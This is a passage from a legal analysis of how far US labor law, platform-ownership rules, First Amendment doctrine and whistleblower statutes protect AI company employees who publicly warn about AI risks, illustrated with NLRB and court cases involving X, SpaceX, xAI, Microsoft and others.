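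X has agreed to give eligible researchers free access to public data and to stop contractually forbidding them from collecting it themselves. The European Commission gave the company six months from July to carry this out, followed by an independent audit (*Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). A board of national regulators had considered the plan insufficient. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that nothing in X's commitments stops it from leaving out the same kinds of data that Meta and TikTok leave out.

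The European Commission's own investigation may reveal more, because the Commission can demand records that X would never publish. In January 2025, it ordered X to hand over internal documents about its recommendation system and keep records of future changes. It extended the investigation a year later (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026), and PPC Land reported that the investigation would now cover the switch to Grok-based ranking. In November 2026, the Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok's feed over its tendency to draw users into "rabbit holes". It does not appear to have issued one on X's ranking, and its published decisions against X don't address whether the company hides posts by Musk's critics.

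## When does US labor law protect a post about AI risk?

An engineer fired over a post might first turn to the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA) of 1935. Section 7 gives employees the right to form unions and to take part in "other concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". Section 8(a)(1) forbids employers to interfere with these rights, for instance by firing or threatening employees who use them. Employees without a union have the same rights. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled for seven non-union machinists whose employer had fired them for walking out of a freezing workshop.

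Lawyers call this kind of conduct protected concerted activity. A post has to pass four tests to qualify:

1. The author is an employee covered by the Act, which leaves out supervisors and managers.
2. The author acts with other employees, on their behalf, or to get them to act.
3. The post is for "mutual aid or protection", which usually means that it concerns pay, hours or other working conditions.
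4. The post isn't so disloyal or dishonest that it loses protection.

An employee has to enforce the Act by filing a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) within six months, and can't sue under it. A regional office investigates, and the agency's chief prosecutor, the General Counsel, decides whether to issue a complaint. If the General Counsel refuses, the employee generally can't challenge that in court. If the General Counsel issues a complaint, the case goes to an administrative law judge, then to the Board, and possibly to a federal appeals court. Companies often give some other reason for a dismissal. The General Counsel then has to show that the protected activity helped to motivate the dismissal, and the company can still win by proving that it would have fired the person anyway.

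The usual remedy for an unlawful firing is reinstatement with back pay. The Board subtracts what the worker earns elsewhere, so a researcher who earned $300,000 a year and found an equally well-paid job after two months would receive about $50,000, plus any lost benefits. That would hardly deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, though reinstatement could be valuable to someone with unvested shares.

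### Acting together

The Board's definition of concerted activity comes from a case about a danger to the public. Kenneth Prill, a driver for Meyers Industries, had complained about the brakes on his truck and trailer. After an accident in Tennessee, he refused to drive the truck home and asked the state authorities to inspect it. Meyers fired him. In *Meyers I* (1984), the Board ruled against Prill because he had acted alone, even though another driver had complained about the same truck. It defined concerted activity as acting "with or on the authority of other employees". *Meyers II* (1986) kept this definition but explained that it includes a single employee who tries to start group action or brings a group's complaint to management.

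A researcher who posts a warning without consulting anyone is in much the same position as Prill. Asking colleagues to do something, such as sign a letter, would help the researcher's case. NLRB prosecutors took up the case of Yao Yue, for example, after she advised her Twitter colleagues to let themselves be fired rather than resign.

Colleagues can also make a post concerted activity by responding to it. In *Triple Play* (2014), a former employee of a sports bar complained on Facebook that she owed state income tax because the bar had botched its paperwork. A cook clicked "Like", and a waitress commented that she owed money too and insulted one of the owners. The bar fired both of them. The Board ruled that they had taken part in a protected discussion among employees, and a federal appeals court agreed. Clicking "Like" on a colleague's post can therefore count as concerted activity, if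 the discussion also passes the other tests.

The Board has changed how generously it applies *Meyers*. In 2019, it made it harder to show that someone who complained in front of colleagues was trying to start group action. In *Miller Plastic* (2023), it went back to considering all the circumstances. The current General Counsel, Crystal Carey, intends to ask the Board to revisit that decision (Carey, 2026, *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*).

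### Disloyalty and falsehood

In 1949, technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, handed out leaflets during a dispute with their employer, the Jefferson Standard Broadcasting Company. In the leaflets, they attacked the station's programs and asked whether it considered Charlotte a second-class city, but they didn't mention the dispute. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the Supreme Court held that the company could fire them for disloyalty, because they had attacked the quality of its product without connecting the attack to their working conditions.

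Employees normally keep their protection if they make an honest mistake, but they lose it if they make a statement they know to be false or show reckless disregard for whether it is true. In *Triple Play*, the Board found neither disloyalty nor malicious falsehood, partly because the comments didn't criticise the bar's food or service. A warning that Grok or ChatGPT is dangerous does criticise the employer's product, so its author would be at greater risk of losing protection under *Jefferson Standard*.

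Two later cases show that employees who connect criticism of a product to their work may or may not be protected. Technicians who installed satellite television for DirecTV told a local news program that their employer's pay policy pushed them to mislead customers. In 2016, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Board's decision in their favor. But in *MikLin* (2017), another appeals court ruled against workers at a chain of Jimmy John's sandwich shops. They had put up posters suggesting that customers might eat sandwiches made by sick employees because the shops gave no paid sick leave. The Board had sided with the workers, but the court considered the posters a disloyal attack on the product, even though they clearly referred to a labor dispute.

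*MikLin* is a discouraging precedent for AI staff. The workers acted together, sought a benefit for themselves and explained how their working conditions endangered the public, but they lost because the court thought their posters would frighten customers away. Engineers who claimed that overwork was making their company's model unsafe could lose for the same reason, at least in the seven states this court covers, from North Dakota to Arkansas. California, where most of the leading AI companies are based, is under a different court.

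### Does danger to the public count?

The main obstacle to protecting safety speech is that the Act protects people as employees, and a warning about AI usually concerns the wider public. In *Eastex* (1978), the Supreme Court interpreted "mutual aid or protection" broadly. Employees of a paper company wanted to hand out a newsletter that criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage and opposed a change to the Texas constitution that would have hurt unions. The company argued that it had no control over either matter. The Court ruled for the employees because Section 7 also covers efforts to improve their position through politics and other channels outside the workplace. But it added that some activities are too weakly connected to employees' interests to be protected.

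The Board has applied that limit to warnings about other people's safety. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), nursing home staff in New York State called a government hotline because they thought the building was dangerously hot for residents. The Board ruled that the Act didn't protect the call, because it concerned the residents' welfare. The heat presumably affected the staff too, but they hadn't complained about that.

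In a more recent opinion, an NLRB attorney concluded that Microsoft acted lawfully when it fired two workers for organising a protest at its headquarters against the war in Gaza, according to Law360's *NLRB Atty. OKs Microsoft's Gaza Protest Firings*. The attorney reasoned that the protest wasn't clearly enough connected to the workers' jobs. The opinion is advice from the agency's lawyers and doesn't bind the Board. AI researchers who warn about a model they built have a closer connection to the subject, but they would still need to show how it affects them as employees.

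The best argument that such warnings qualify for protection relies on cases about nurses. In 2007, the Board protected nurses at a Las Vegas hospital who had publicly criticised its staffing levels, although much of their criticism concerned patients. Understaffing endangers patients and makes each nurse's job harder. Similarly, if an AI company cuts the time for safety tests from six weeks to one, its testers have to work faster and may have to approve results they haven't checked. They may also be blamed if the model later hurts someone. On this view, a safety researcher who asks for more testing is asking for the means to do the job properly, as the nurses were.

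The obvious objection to this argument is that it would turn almost any criticism of a business decision into a complaint about working conditions, because nearly every decision about a product changes somebody's work. The Court in *Eastex* wanted to avoid that result. *Waters of Orchard Park* also suggests that the Board will consider what employees complained about, rather than what they could have complained about. An AI catastrophe that killed the company's staff would harm them as members of the public rather than as employees.

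The reply seems right about a post that only describes what a model can do, but much weaker against a post about deadlines, workloads or threats from managers. The Act therefore gives a researcher worried about biological weapons an incentive to complain about late nights in the testing team instead, because that complaint is safer, even if the late nights are the least important part of the story.

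### Supervisors and managers

The NLRA excludes supervisors. Under Section 2(11), a person is a supervisor if they have the authority to do any one of twelve things, including hiring, firing, promoting, disciplining, assigning work and "responsibly" directing other people, and they use that authority with independent judgment and in the employer's interest. A person also qualifies if they make recommendations about such matters that the employer generally follows.

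Whoever claims that someone is a supervisor has to prove it, and a job title isn't enough. In *Oakwood Healthcare* (2006), the Board decided that directing others makes someone a supervisor only if that person is accountable for how well the others do the work. A tech lead who reviews colleagues' code and suggests who should fix a bug may still be an employee under the Act. A lead who decides which researcher gets which project, and whose own performance review depends on the results, is probably a supervisor.

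The Supreme Court has also excluded managers from the Act, meaning people who make company policy or have real discretion in carrying it out, even if nobody reports to them. Someone who writes an AI company's rules for releasing dangerous models could therefore lose protection. The exclusion doesn't cover ordinary researchers, because the Act expressly protects professional employees, and using expert judgment in one's own work isn't making policy.

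These exclusions matter for safety speech because the people who know most about a company's decisions tend to be senior. Timnit Gebru co-led her team at Google, which described her as a manager when it ended her employment. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, so the Act probably did not protect him when he publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon's warning. In *Parker-Robb Chevrolet* (1982), the Board held that an employer may fire a supervisor for taking part in concerted activity, such as a protest by their staff, but not for refusing to break the Act, for instance by refusing to punish the employees who protested.

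### Three posts

Suppose four engineers at an AI company in California publish a post on X under their own names: "Managers are pressing us to approve a release before we finish the safety tests. We work until midnight, and our director warned us that objecting would hurt our reviews." None of them supervises anyone. They are acting together and complaining about hours, pressure and threats to their pay. Unlike the technicians in *Jefferson Standard*, they also explain how the danger arises from their working conditions. If the post is true, the Act probably protects it.

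They could still lose that protection. If they attached unpublished test results, the company could argue that it fired them for revealing trade secrets. If they urged customers to cancel their subscriptions, the company would cite *MikLin*.

Suppose a researcher at the same company posts: "Our next model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. We should not release it." This warning is arguably far more important, but the Act probably doesn't protect it, because the researcher acted alone and said nothing about anyone's working conditions. If three colleagues also signed the post, it would be concerted, but it still wouldn't address working conditions. The researcher could add that the company had ordered the team to stop testing for biological risks. That would at least connect the post to the team's work, but the Board might still decide that the post was mainly about the public.

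A team lead who published either post would probably have no protection. If the lead signed the engineers' post, the company could fire the lead but not the engineers. Firing the lead might still frighten the engineers, and it would remove the person most able to confirm what they said.

| Post | Covered employee? | Concerted? | Mutual aid or protection? | Loyal and honest? | Does the Act protect it? |
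| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four engineers on release pressure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| One researcher on biological weapons | Yes | No | Probably not | Uncertain | Probably not |
| Team lead on release pressure | Probably not | Yes, if the engineers take part | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| Team lead on biological weapons | Probably not | No | Probably not | Uncertain | No |

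Real cases tend to resemble the lone researcher's. Benjamin De Kraker ranked AI models on his own, and the ranking had nothing to do with his working conditions. Shane Jones wrote his LinkedIn letter about DALL-E 3 alone and for the public's benefit. The Twitter employees who criticised Musk on Slack in November 2022 had a better claim to protection, at least if they were discussing layoffs or the dismissal of colleagues.

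### Social media policies

An employer can also violate the Act by having a rule that discourages protected activity, even if it never enforces the rule. The Board has repeatedly changed its test for such rules. In *Boeing* (2017), a case about a ban on taking photographs at work, it weighed a rule's effect on employees' rights against the employer's reasons for it, and treated whole categories of rules as lawful. In 2020, it used this approach to uphold a pawnbroker's ban on disparaging the company.

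The Board overruled *Boeing* in *Stericycle* (2023). The General Counsel must now show that a rule could reasonably discourage employees from using their rights. The Board judges this from the position of an employee who depends on the job and is thinking about speaking up. The employer can defend the rule by proving that it serves a legitimate and substantial business interest that a narrower rule could not serve.

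Under *Stericycle*, a company could probably ban staff from posting the technical details of unreleased models, but probably not from posting anything that harms its reputation. xAI's confidentiality agreement is a less clear case. Read literally, its catch-all for information useful to competitors covers salaries, because competitors could use them to poach staff, and employees have a right to discuss their pay. OpenAI's rule against unauthorised "alternative communication channels" might also be vulnerable if staff could reasonably read it as forbidding a private group chat about their hours.

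Striking down a rule would help safety speech only indirectly. Staff might feel freer to post in general, but someone fired for warning about biological weapons would still have to show that the warning was closely enough related to the concerns of Section 7.

*Stericycle* appears to have remained in force in early December 2026, but it may not last, because Carey has asked the Board to overturn it in a case involving Honeywell. The request changes nothing by itself, and regional offices still apply the existing test, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. The Board traditionally overturns precedents only with three votes, and the confirmation of a third Republican member in August provided them (Blank Rome, 2026). The new majority first used its votes on a different question in September, when it reversed a decision that had given employees some leeway for outbursts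 during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. Engineers who insult their chief executive in an otherwise protected post may therefore be taking a bigger risk than before.

Carey also wants to overturn *McLaren Macomb* (2023), which held that an employer can violate the Act just by offering an employee a severance agreement with overly broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. Under that decision, OpenAI's old exit agreements would arguably have been unlawful for staff who weren't supervisors or managers.

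### The SpaceX open letter

The best-known attempt to use the Act against one of Musk's companies began in June 2022, four months before he bought Twitter. A group of SpaceX employees circulated an open letter inside the company about Musk's behaviour, including his tweets. They called him a source of distraction and embarrassment, and asked SpaceX to distance itself from his posts and reaffirm its harassment policies, according to Proskauer's *What's Next After NLRB Dismissal of SpaceX Suit*.

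SpaceX fired four of the letter's authors the next day, citing their part in "conceiving, writing, and distributing" it (Santiago, 2026, *SpaceX loses bid to force fired workers’ harassment case into arbitration*). It then investigated who else had helped and fired four more. The eight allege that Musk personally ordered the authors fired, according to Equal Rights Advocates, a women's rights organisation. SpaceX said it had fired them for breaking company policies.

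The eight engineers had a stronger case than most people who warn about AI. They had clearly acted together and complained about sexual harassment at work, which is a working condition. They had also written to their own management and had not disparaged the company's rockets. They filed charges in November 2022, and the NLRB issued a complaint on 3 January 2024.

SpaceX sued the NLRB the next day, arguing that the agency's structure was unconstitutional, partly because the president could not freely remove its members and judges. In May 2024, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, halted the NLRB's case against SpaceX while it considered an appeal, as Proskauer's *Launching into New Territory (Continued)* (2024) reported.

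Many accounts confuse this case with the one about SpaceX's severance agreements. The severance case led to *Space Exploration v. NLRB* (2025), in which the Fifth Circuit upheld orders blocking the NLRB from pursuing SpaceX and two other companies. The court thought the companies would probably win their constitutional argument. NLRB prosecutors dropped the severance case that December, according to *NLRB Prosecutors Drop Challenge To SpaceX Severance Pact* (Brill, 2025).

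SpaceX defeated the charges over the letter with a different argument. The NLRA doesn't apply to employers that fall under the Railway Labor Act, a 1926 law that Congress extended to airlines in 1936. SpaceX claimed to be a "common carrier by air", a company that offers air transport to the public. In March 2024, the NLRB rejected its request to dismiss the case on this ground. After a change of administration, the NLRB's acting General Counsel joined SpaceX in asking the court to let another agency, the National Mediation Board, give its opinion.

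In January, the National Mediation Board agreed with SpaceX in *53 NMB No. 8* (2026). The Board reasoned that rockets pass through the same airspace as planes, that SpaceX advertises its launches to anyone who can pay, and that it carries letters to astronauts under government contracts. The engineers had objected that Congress never extended the law to space travel and that SpaceX chooses its customers. The NLRB dismissed their charges in February. Its docket for one of them, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp*, records an appeal in March and a denial letter on 26 May. The Fifth Circuit dismissed SpaceX's own appeal in June, according to Mealey's *5th Circuit Tosses SpaceX Appeal in NLRB Suit After NMB Jurisdiction Decision* (2026).

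After three and a half years, nobody had ruled on whether the Act protected the letter. The constitutional dispute may also have become less important. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026), the Supreme Court held that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. According to Proskauer's *What the Supreme Court's Slaughter Decision Means for the NLRB*, it is highly likely that the same reasoning applies to the Board. If so, a new president could replace the Board's majority at once, which could quickly change whether the Act protects a post.

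The engineers are still suing SpaceX for harassment and retaliation. On 10 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, ruled 2–1 that SpaceX could not force the lawsuit into private arbitration. The ruling would not help someone fired over a warning about AI, because it depended on a federal law that lets people who allege sexual harassment or assault avoid arbitration.

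### What the ruling means for xAI staff

SpaceX bought xAI in the same month that the NLRB dropped the engineers' charges. If xAI's staff now fall under the Railway Labor Act, they have lost most of what the NLRA offers. That act protects people who organise unions, but it doesn't clearly protect workers who act together without a union, and no agency prosecutes employers on a worker's behalf under it.

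The opinion on SpaceX doesn't settle the question. It relied on submissions from the summer of 2025, doesn't mention xAI, and covers only SpaceX and "its employees involved in space transportation operations". A footnote discusses a 1963 Ninth Circuit decision about Pan American World Airways employees who maintained a nuclear research station. The court refused to treat them as airline workers because their work had nothing to do with air transport. The footnote distinguishes the SpaceX engineers on the ground that nobody had denied their work was related to transport. An employee who trains Grok could convincingly argue that their own work is unrelated to transport.

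The corporate structure may also matter. If xAI's staff work for a separate subsidiary, the National Mediation Board normally treats them as covered only if a carrier controls the subsidiary and they do work that airline or railway staff traditionally do. SpaceX controls xAI, but training chatbots isn't traditional airline or railway work. If SpaceX employs the staff directly, it can point out that the statute covers anyone who "performs any work" for a carrier. The staff would then have to rely on the Pan American decision, which would be harder for an engineer who builds AI for rocket launches than for one who works on Grok.

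Most xAI staff probably fall under the NLRA, but they may struggle to get the NLRB to enforce it. Bloomberg Government's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk's SpaceX* (2026) reported that the NLRB had signalled it would avoid future cases against SpaceX. If the four engineers in the example worked at xAI, they would first have to persuade the General Counsel that the NLRA applied to them, and they would have almost no way to challenge a refusal.

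## Does it matter in law that the employer owns the channel?

An engineer whom the NLRA clearly covers might still lose protection by posting on a platform the employer owns. Neither the Board nor the Supreme Court appears to have decided whether ownership matters. The closest case involves Yao Yue, a principal engineer whom Twitter fired over a tweet.

### The Yao Yue case

In November 2022, Musk told Twitter's staff that if they could get to an office and didn't, he would treat them as having resigned. Yue tweeted to her colleagues, "Don't resign, let him fire you," and pointed out that they would gain "literally nothing" by resigning, according to Axios' *X illegally fired worker who opposed Musk's return-to-office order*. She posted a similar message on Slack. Business Insider reported that Twitter fired her five days later and told her only that she had violated an unspecified company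 policy.

In October 2023, the NLRB's prosecutors issued their first formal complaint against the company, by then called X. They alleged that X had fired Yue to punish her and to discourage her colleagues from acting together (Eidelson, 2023, *Elon Musk's X illegally fired employee for publicly blasting the company's return*). X had already settled with another former employee, whom the prosecutors concluded it had illegally punished for protesting against the same policy.

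Eidelson (2024) reported in *Elon Musk fired an X employee over a social media post protesting* that, when the hearing opened in January 2024, X's lawyer argued that Yue was a supervisor, whom the Act doesn't protect, and that in any case she had called for insubordination. The NLRB's lawyer replied that Yue had lost her management role in Musk's reorganisation before she posted, and that she had only advised people against resigning. Wilma Liebman, who chaired the Board under President Obama, said she would be "shocked" if the Board accepted the insubordination argument.

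The Board never had to consider this question. On 9 July 2024, Judge Sharon Steckler dismissed the complaint because Yue was a supervisor, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Prevails Against Charges It Retaliated for Anti-Musk Comments* (2024). The docket in the NLRB's *Twitter, Inc* records that the Board adopted the decision on 3 September "in the absence of exceptions", meaning that neither side had objected to it. The Board doesn't treat decisions adopted this way as precedent.

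Once a judge finds that someone is a supervisor, it no longer matters what the person said or where. The ruling therefore doesn't help predict what would happen to an ordinary engineer who posted the same words. X's two defences didn't depend on its ownership of Twitter either, and another employer could have used both against a post on Facebook.

### Speech on the employer's property

An employer can require people to work during working hours, but it generally can't stop them from discussing a union on its property in their own time unless there are special circumstances, such as a threat to production or discipline. This basic rule comes from *Republic Aviation v. NLRB* (1945). Republic Aviation, an aircraft maker on Long Island, banned all soliciting on its premises. It fired a worker who handed out union cards to colleagues during lunch breaks, and three others who refused to take off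 union badges. The Supreme Court upheld the National Labor Relations Board's ruling for the workers.

*Republic Aviation* is still good law, but the Board has changed its mind about whether similar reasoning applies to computers. *Purple Communications* (2014) involved sign-language interpreters who could open their work email on their own phones and computers. The Board ruled that employees who have email for work may presumptively use it to organise in their own time, as Farella Braun + Martel's *NLRB Limits Employers’ Ability to Restrict Employee Email Use During Nonworking Time* explained. The Board saw email as a place where colleagues naturally talk, much like a factory canteen.

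The Board reversed itself five years later in *Caesars Entertainment* (2019). It ruled three to one that employees "have no statutory right to use employer equipment, including IT resources", for protected activity, as the law firm Benesch reported. The NLRB's *Board Restores Employers’ Right to Restrict Use of Email* sets out two limits. The employer must not discriminate against union or other protected messages, and it can't ban email where that is the only reasonable way for employees to reach one another during breaks. Few AI researchers could rely on the second limit, since they have phones and can start a group chat.

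*Caesars* appears to remain in force. Jennifer Abruzzo, the General Counsel under President Biden, wanted the Board to overturn it, but the Board's Democratic majority didn't do so. The Board had too few members to decide cases from January 2025 to January 2026, according to Ogletree Deakins' *Practical NLRB Advisor Issue 31*. Its current Republican majority has little reason to overturn a rule that an earlier Republican majority wrote.

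A company can ban staff from using its Slack for anything but work, and that ban would cover a discussion of whether managers are rushing a safety test. But the company can't allow messages praising the schedule and punish only complaints about it.

### Is a public platform like company email?

X could argue that its platform falls under *Caesars*. Its servers are company equipment, just as an email server is, and the Board's announcement referred to "email and other IT systems" without limiting the rule to internal ones. Letting the public in doesn't make the platform public property. In *Lechmere v. NLRB* (1992), the Supreme Court allowed a shop to keep union organisers out of a car park that its customers used freely. X could add that its terms let it close anyone's account without a reason, so its staff can hardly have a stronger right to post than everyone else.

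But *Lechmere* concerned organisers who didn't work for the shop, and employees have stronger rights on their employer's property than outsiders do. An engineer who posts on X from a phone in the evening also isn't using a tool the company supplied for work. The engineer accepted the same terms and sees the same advertisements as hundreds of millions of other people. If anything, the platform is more like the canteen at Republic Aviation than an email system, because the owner has already invited people in to talk.

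The reasoning in *Caesars* also fits a public platform badly. The majority justified the employer's control of email partly by pointing out that employees could organise elsewhere, including on social media. That argument becomes circular if the employer also owns the social network and has the same control over it. X's staff could still use Bluesky or LinkedIn, but a post there would reach fewer of the AI researchers whom an xAI engineer most needs to persuade.

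The employee seems to have the better argument in a dismissal case. Under *Caesars*, an employer may decide whether staff can use its equipment, and X has allowed its staff to post along with everyone else. Musk tweeted that he loved it when people complained about Twitter on Twitter. If X then fires someone over a protected complaint, it is punishing the complaint, since it allowed the employee to use the platform.

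X would be in a stronger position if it first banned staff from using the platform to post about their work, and applied the ban equally to praise and criticism. The Board might well uphold such a ban under *Caesars*. But it would also stop engineers from promoting Grok on the platform, which gives X a good commercial reason not to adopt it.

Yue's two messages show how the difference could matter. If Twitter had banned personal messages on Slack, as it could have, her Slack message would probably have been unprotected even if she had been an ordinary employee. Her tweet would have been much more likely to be protected. An employee of a company that owns a platform may therefore be legally safer complaining in public than on the company's internal system, even though complaining in public probably feels riskier.

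### The choice of a public platform can count against the employee

A recent decision suggests that posting on X can weaken a claim even when the employer doesn't own the platform. In June 2022, Felicia Sonmez, a reporter at The Washington Post, objected on Twitter to a sexist joke that a colleague had retweeted. The colleague apologised, and the newspaper condemned the retweet and suspended him for a month. Sonmez kept tweeting for several days about sexism, the abuse she was receiving and the newspaper's handling of it, and The Post fired her.

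Judge Giannasi (2025) ruled against Sonmez in the case *The Washington Post*. She had described Twitter as "our workplace", but he found that it "was not Sonmez's workplace", because The Post encouraged but did not require its reporters to use the site. He also found her tweets reckless and disloyal, since she had accused The Post of ignoring the joke when she knew it had acted.

His reasoning about the audience is more worrying for AI staff. Under the Board's test, people outside the company must be able to tell from a message that it is about a labor dispute, so that they can judge it critically. Giannasi thought Twitter's users were poorly placed to do that, because they respond quickly and often know little about the subject. He contrasted Sonmez's tweets with a union official's two-minute statement on safety to a state legislative committee, which the Board had held to be protected in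 *Oncor* (2024). On that reasoning, a complaint about rushed safety tests is more likely to be protected if it is made at a legislative hearing than in a thread on X.

Giannasi's decision doesn't bind the Board in other cases, and much of it depended on how many subjects Sonmez had covered. That reasoning would be harder to apply to engineers who explained their dispute in a single post than to someone who posted dozens of loosely connected complaints.

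An engineer at X would have a strong argument that the platform is part of the workplace, because it is the company's product and some staff work on it all day. That helps an employee who relies on *Republic Aviation*, which protects conversations at work. But it also helps the company argue that an attack on the platform is an attack on its product, which makes disloyalty easier to prove.

### The owner's right to free speech

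X has rights of its own if the government tries to control what it publishes. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large platforms moderate content. Florida's law included limits on action against political candidates and news organisations, and Texas's barred platforms from discriminating by viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), all nine Supreme Court justices voted to send both cases back, without striking down either law, because the lower courts had not examined the full range of services and conduct that the laws covered.

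The majority nevertheless considered the ranking of Facebook's main feed protected expression, like a newspaper's choice of articles, and reasoned that Texas could not interfere with it merely to achieve a better balance of views. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett asked whether a platform's owners still express anything of their own if they leave the decisions to an AI tool.

That doubt matters for X's Grok-based feed. If the model ranks an engineer's warning low because it predicts that few people will like it, X has a fairly weak claim to be expressing a view, but nobody has retaliated against the engineer either. X has a much stronger claim to be exercising editorial judgement if Musk orders his staff to suppress the warning because he disagrees with it, so the Constitution may protect deliberate suppression more, even though it is the worse act.

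The First Amendment also limits what the NLRB can do about the owner's own posts. The Fifth Circuit's *Tesla, Incorporated v. National Labor Relations Board* (2024) concerned a tweet that Musk posted in 2018, while a union was trying to organise Tesla's factory in Fremont, California. Musk wrote that nothing stopped the workers from voting for a union, then asked, "But why pay union dues & give up stock options for nothing?" The Board considered this a threat to take away the workers' stock options and ordered Musk to delete the tweet.

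The full Fifth Circuit threw out the order. The judges who joined the main opinion assumed, without deciding, that the NLRA applies to speech on Twitter and that the tweet violated it. They reasoned that the tweet was still protected speech, and that the remedy for bad speech is "more speech, not enforced silence". Eight judges dissented, arguing in part that the First Amendment doesn't protect illegal threats. 600 Camp's *Whither Tesla?* (2024) pointed out that only eight of the seventeen judges had joined the main opinion. One more agreed only with the result.

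Musk did not own Twitter when he wrote the tweet, so the court considered his speech as an employer, not as a platform owner. The decision could still matter to X and xAI, because a company can generally appeal a Board decision wherever it does business. Tesla took a dispute about a California factory to a court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and Musk's other companies could do the same.

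### Dismissal and downranking

A 1984 newspaper case involved both the punishment of an employee and the suppression of his writing. Mitchell Stoddard wrote a weekly column for The Herald News in New Jersey and joined a union's organising committee. The staff voted for the union in August 1980. According to Stoddard, a colleague told him that an executive, "madder than hell", had pulled the column within half an hour of the election. The paper claimed it no longer let reporters write columns, but it kept printing columns by other reporters.

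In *Passaic Daily News v. National Labor Relations Board* (1984), Judge Van Dusen held for a federal appeals court in Washington that the newspaper's cancellation of a column was illegal retaliation. The newspaper argued that the First Amendment barred the Board from asking about its motives. He rejected this, relying on *Associated Press v. NLRB* (1937), in which the Supreme Court held that a news agency could not fire an editorial employee for union activity. But he refused to enforce the part of the Board's order requiring the paper to resume the column, because the government can't make a newspaper print what it doesn't want to.

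He thought an order that only forbade the paper to discriminate against Stoddard would be "a much closer case", and sent the matter back to the Board to find another remedy. The Board issued a new order in September 1985. *Publish—or Else* (1986), a sharply critical article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argued that this order still involved the Board in the paper's editorial decisions.

If courts treat X like The Herald News, labor law can cover the firing of an engineer for a protected post. *Associated Press* is strong authority for this because it held that even a company whose whole business is publishing had no constitutional right to fire someone for organizing. *Moody* protects X's choice of what to show people, but it doesn't obviously extend to whom X employs.

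Downranking is much harder to challenge. Stoddard's column was part of his job, so Van Dusen could treat the loss of the column as a demotion. Posting on X isn't part of most xAI engineers' jobs, and someone whose post loses half its readers keeps the same title and salary. The NLRB's prosecutors could still argue that downranking the post interfered with protected activity, which the Act also forbids. They would have to prove that X downranked the post because of that activity, and X would argue that after *Moody* even a finding against it would punish editorial expression.

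| What the owner does | Could the NLRA reach it? | Likely remedy if the NLRB wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fires the author of a protected post | Yes | Reinstatement and back pay |
| Bans staff from posting about work on its platform | Unsettled, because of *Caesars* | Withdrawal of the ban |
| Removes or downranks a protected post | Possibly | A notice to staff, but probably no order to restore the post |
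| Threatens staff in a post of its own | Probably, if it is a real threat | A notice to staff, but no deletion in the Fifth Circuit |

Timing would make a downranking case even harder. After a critical post, an engineer could need almost four months to detect that X had halved their audience. That would leave about ten weeks before the six-month filing deadline to find a lawyer and prepare the case, although the NLRB can start the six months later if an employer concealed what it did. Filing would help because the NLRB can demand internal documents, which might show in a day what the engineer could only estimate from view counts.

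Staff who campaigned against downranking itself might lose protection altogether. In 2006, journalists at the Santa Barbara News-Press fought its owner over who controlled the paper's content. Judge Williams (2012), writing for the appeals court that had decided Stoddard's case, held that the Act didn't protect most of their campaign. If X engineers demanded that the company stop downranking posts about AI risk, X could argue that they too were trying to take over an editorial decision. xAI might make the same argument about staff who object to Grok's answers, though it would first have to show that those answers are the company's own speech.

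The same newspaper later claimed that the First Amendment also protected it from liability for other labor violations. The claim failed because the paper hadn't raised its main argument before the Board, according to the NLRB's *Region Prevails Before the DC Circuit*. The court therefore didn't decide how far the protection extends.

These questions are more likely to reach the NLRB through a case against Microsoft than one against X, because the NLRB has signalled that it will avoid cases against SpaceX, which now owns X. The NLRB already handles complaints by Microsoft's staff, and Microsoft has already told Shane Jones to remove a warning from LinkedIn. If several Microsoft engineers posted such a warning together, tied it to their working conditions and lost their jobs over it, the NLRB would have to decide whether Microsoft's ownership of LinkedIn made any difference.

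## Which other laws cover a warning made in public?

The NLRA gives little protection to a researcher who acts alone in warning that a model could kill people. Whistleblower laws fit that warning better, but most protect it only if it goes to the government or to someone inside the company. Several American laws would protect a researcher from being fired for sending a letter to a regulator, but not for posting the same letter on X.

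| Law | Whom it covers | What they may disclose | To whom | Main remedies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the Act | Attorney general, federal authorities, some people in the company | Court orders, legal fees, remedies under other state laws |
| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | Suspected breaches of the law | Government agencies, some people in the company | Lost pay, damages, legal fees |
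| California's law on political activity | All employees | Support for a candidate or cause | Anyone | Damages |
| California's law on working conditions | All employees | Working conditions, but not trade secrets | Anyone | Complaint to the state's Labor Commissioner |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Possible breaches of securities law | Staff of the securities regulator | Penalty paid to the government |
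| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, neglected dangers, weak security | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, some people in the company | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Current and former employees, some contractors | Breaches of the law and dangers to the public | Public bodies, supervisors | Reinstatement, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages |
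| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, job applicants, former staff | Breaches of EU law in listed areas | The company, authorities and, on conditions, the public | Compensation, immunity from lawsuits |

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its whistleblower rules protect only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That should include someone who tests models for biological risks, but probably not an engineer who builds training software and notices something alarming. The Act doesn't mention contractors or former employees.

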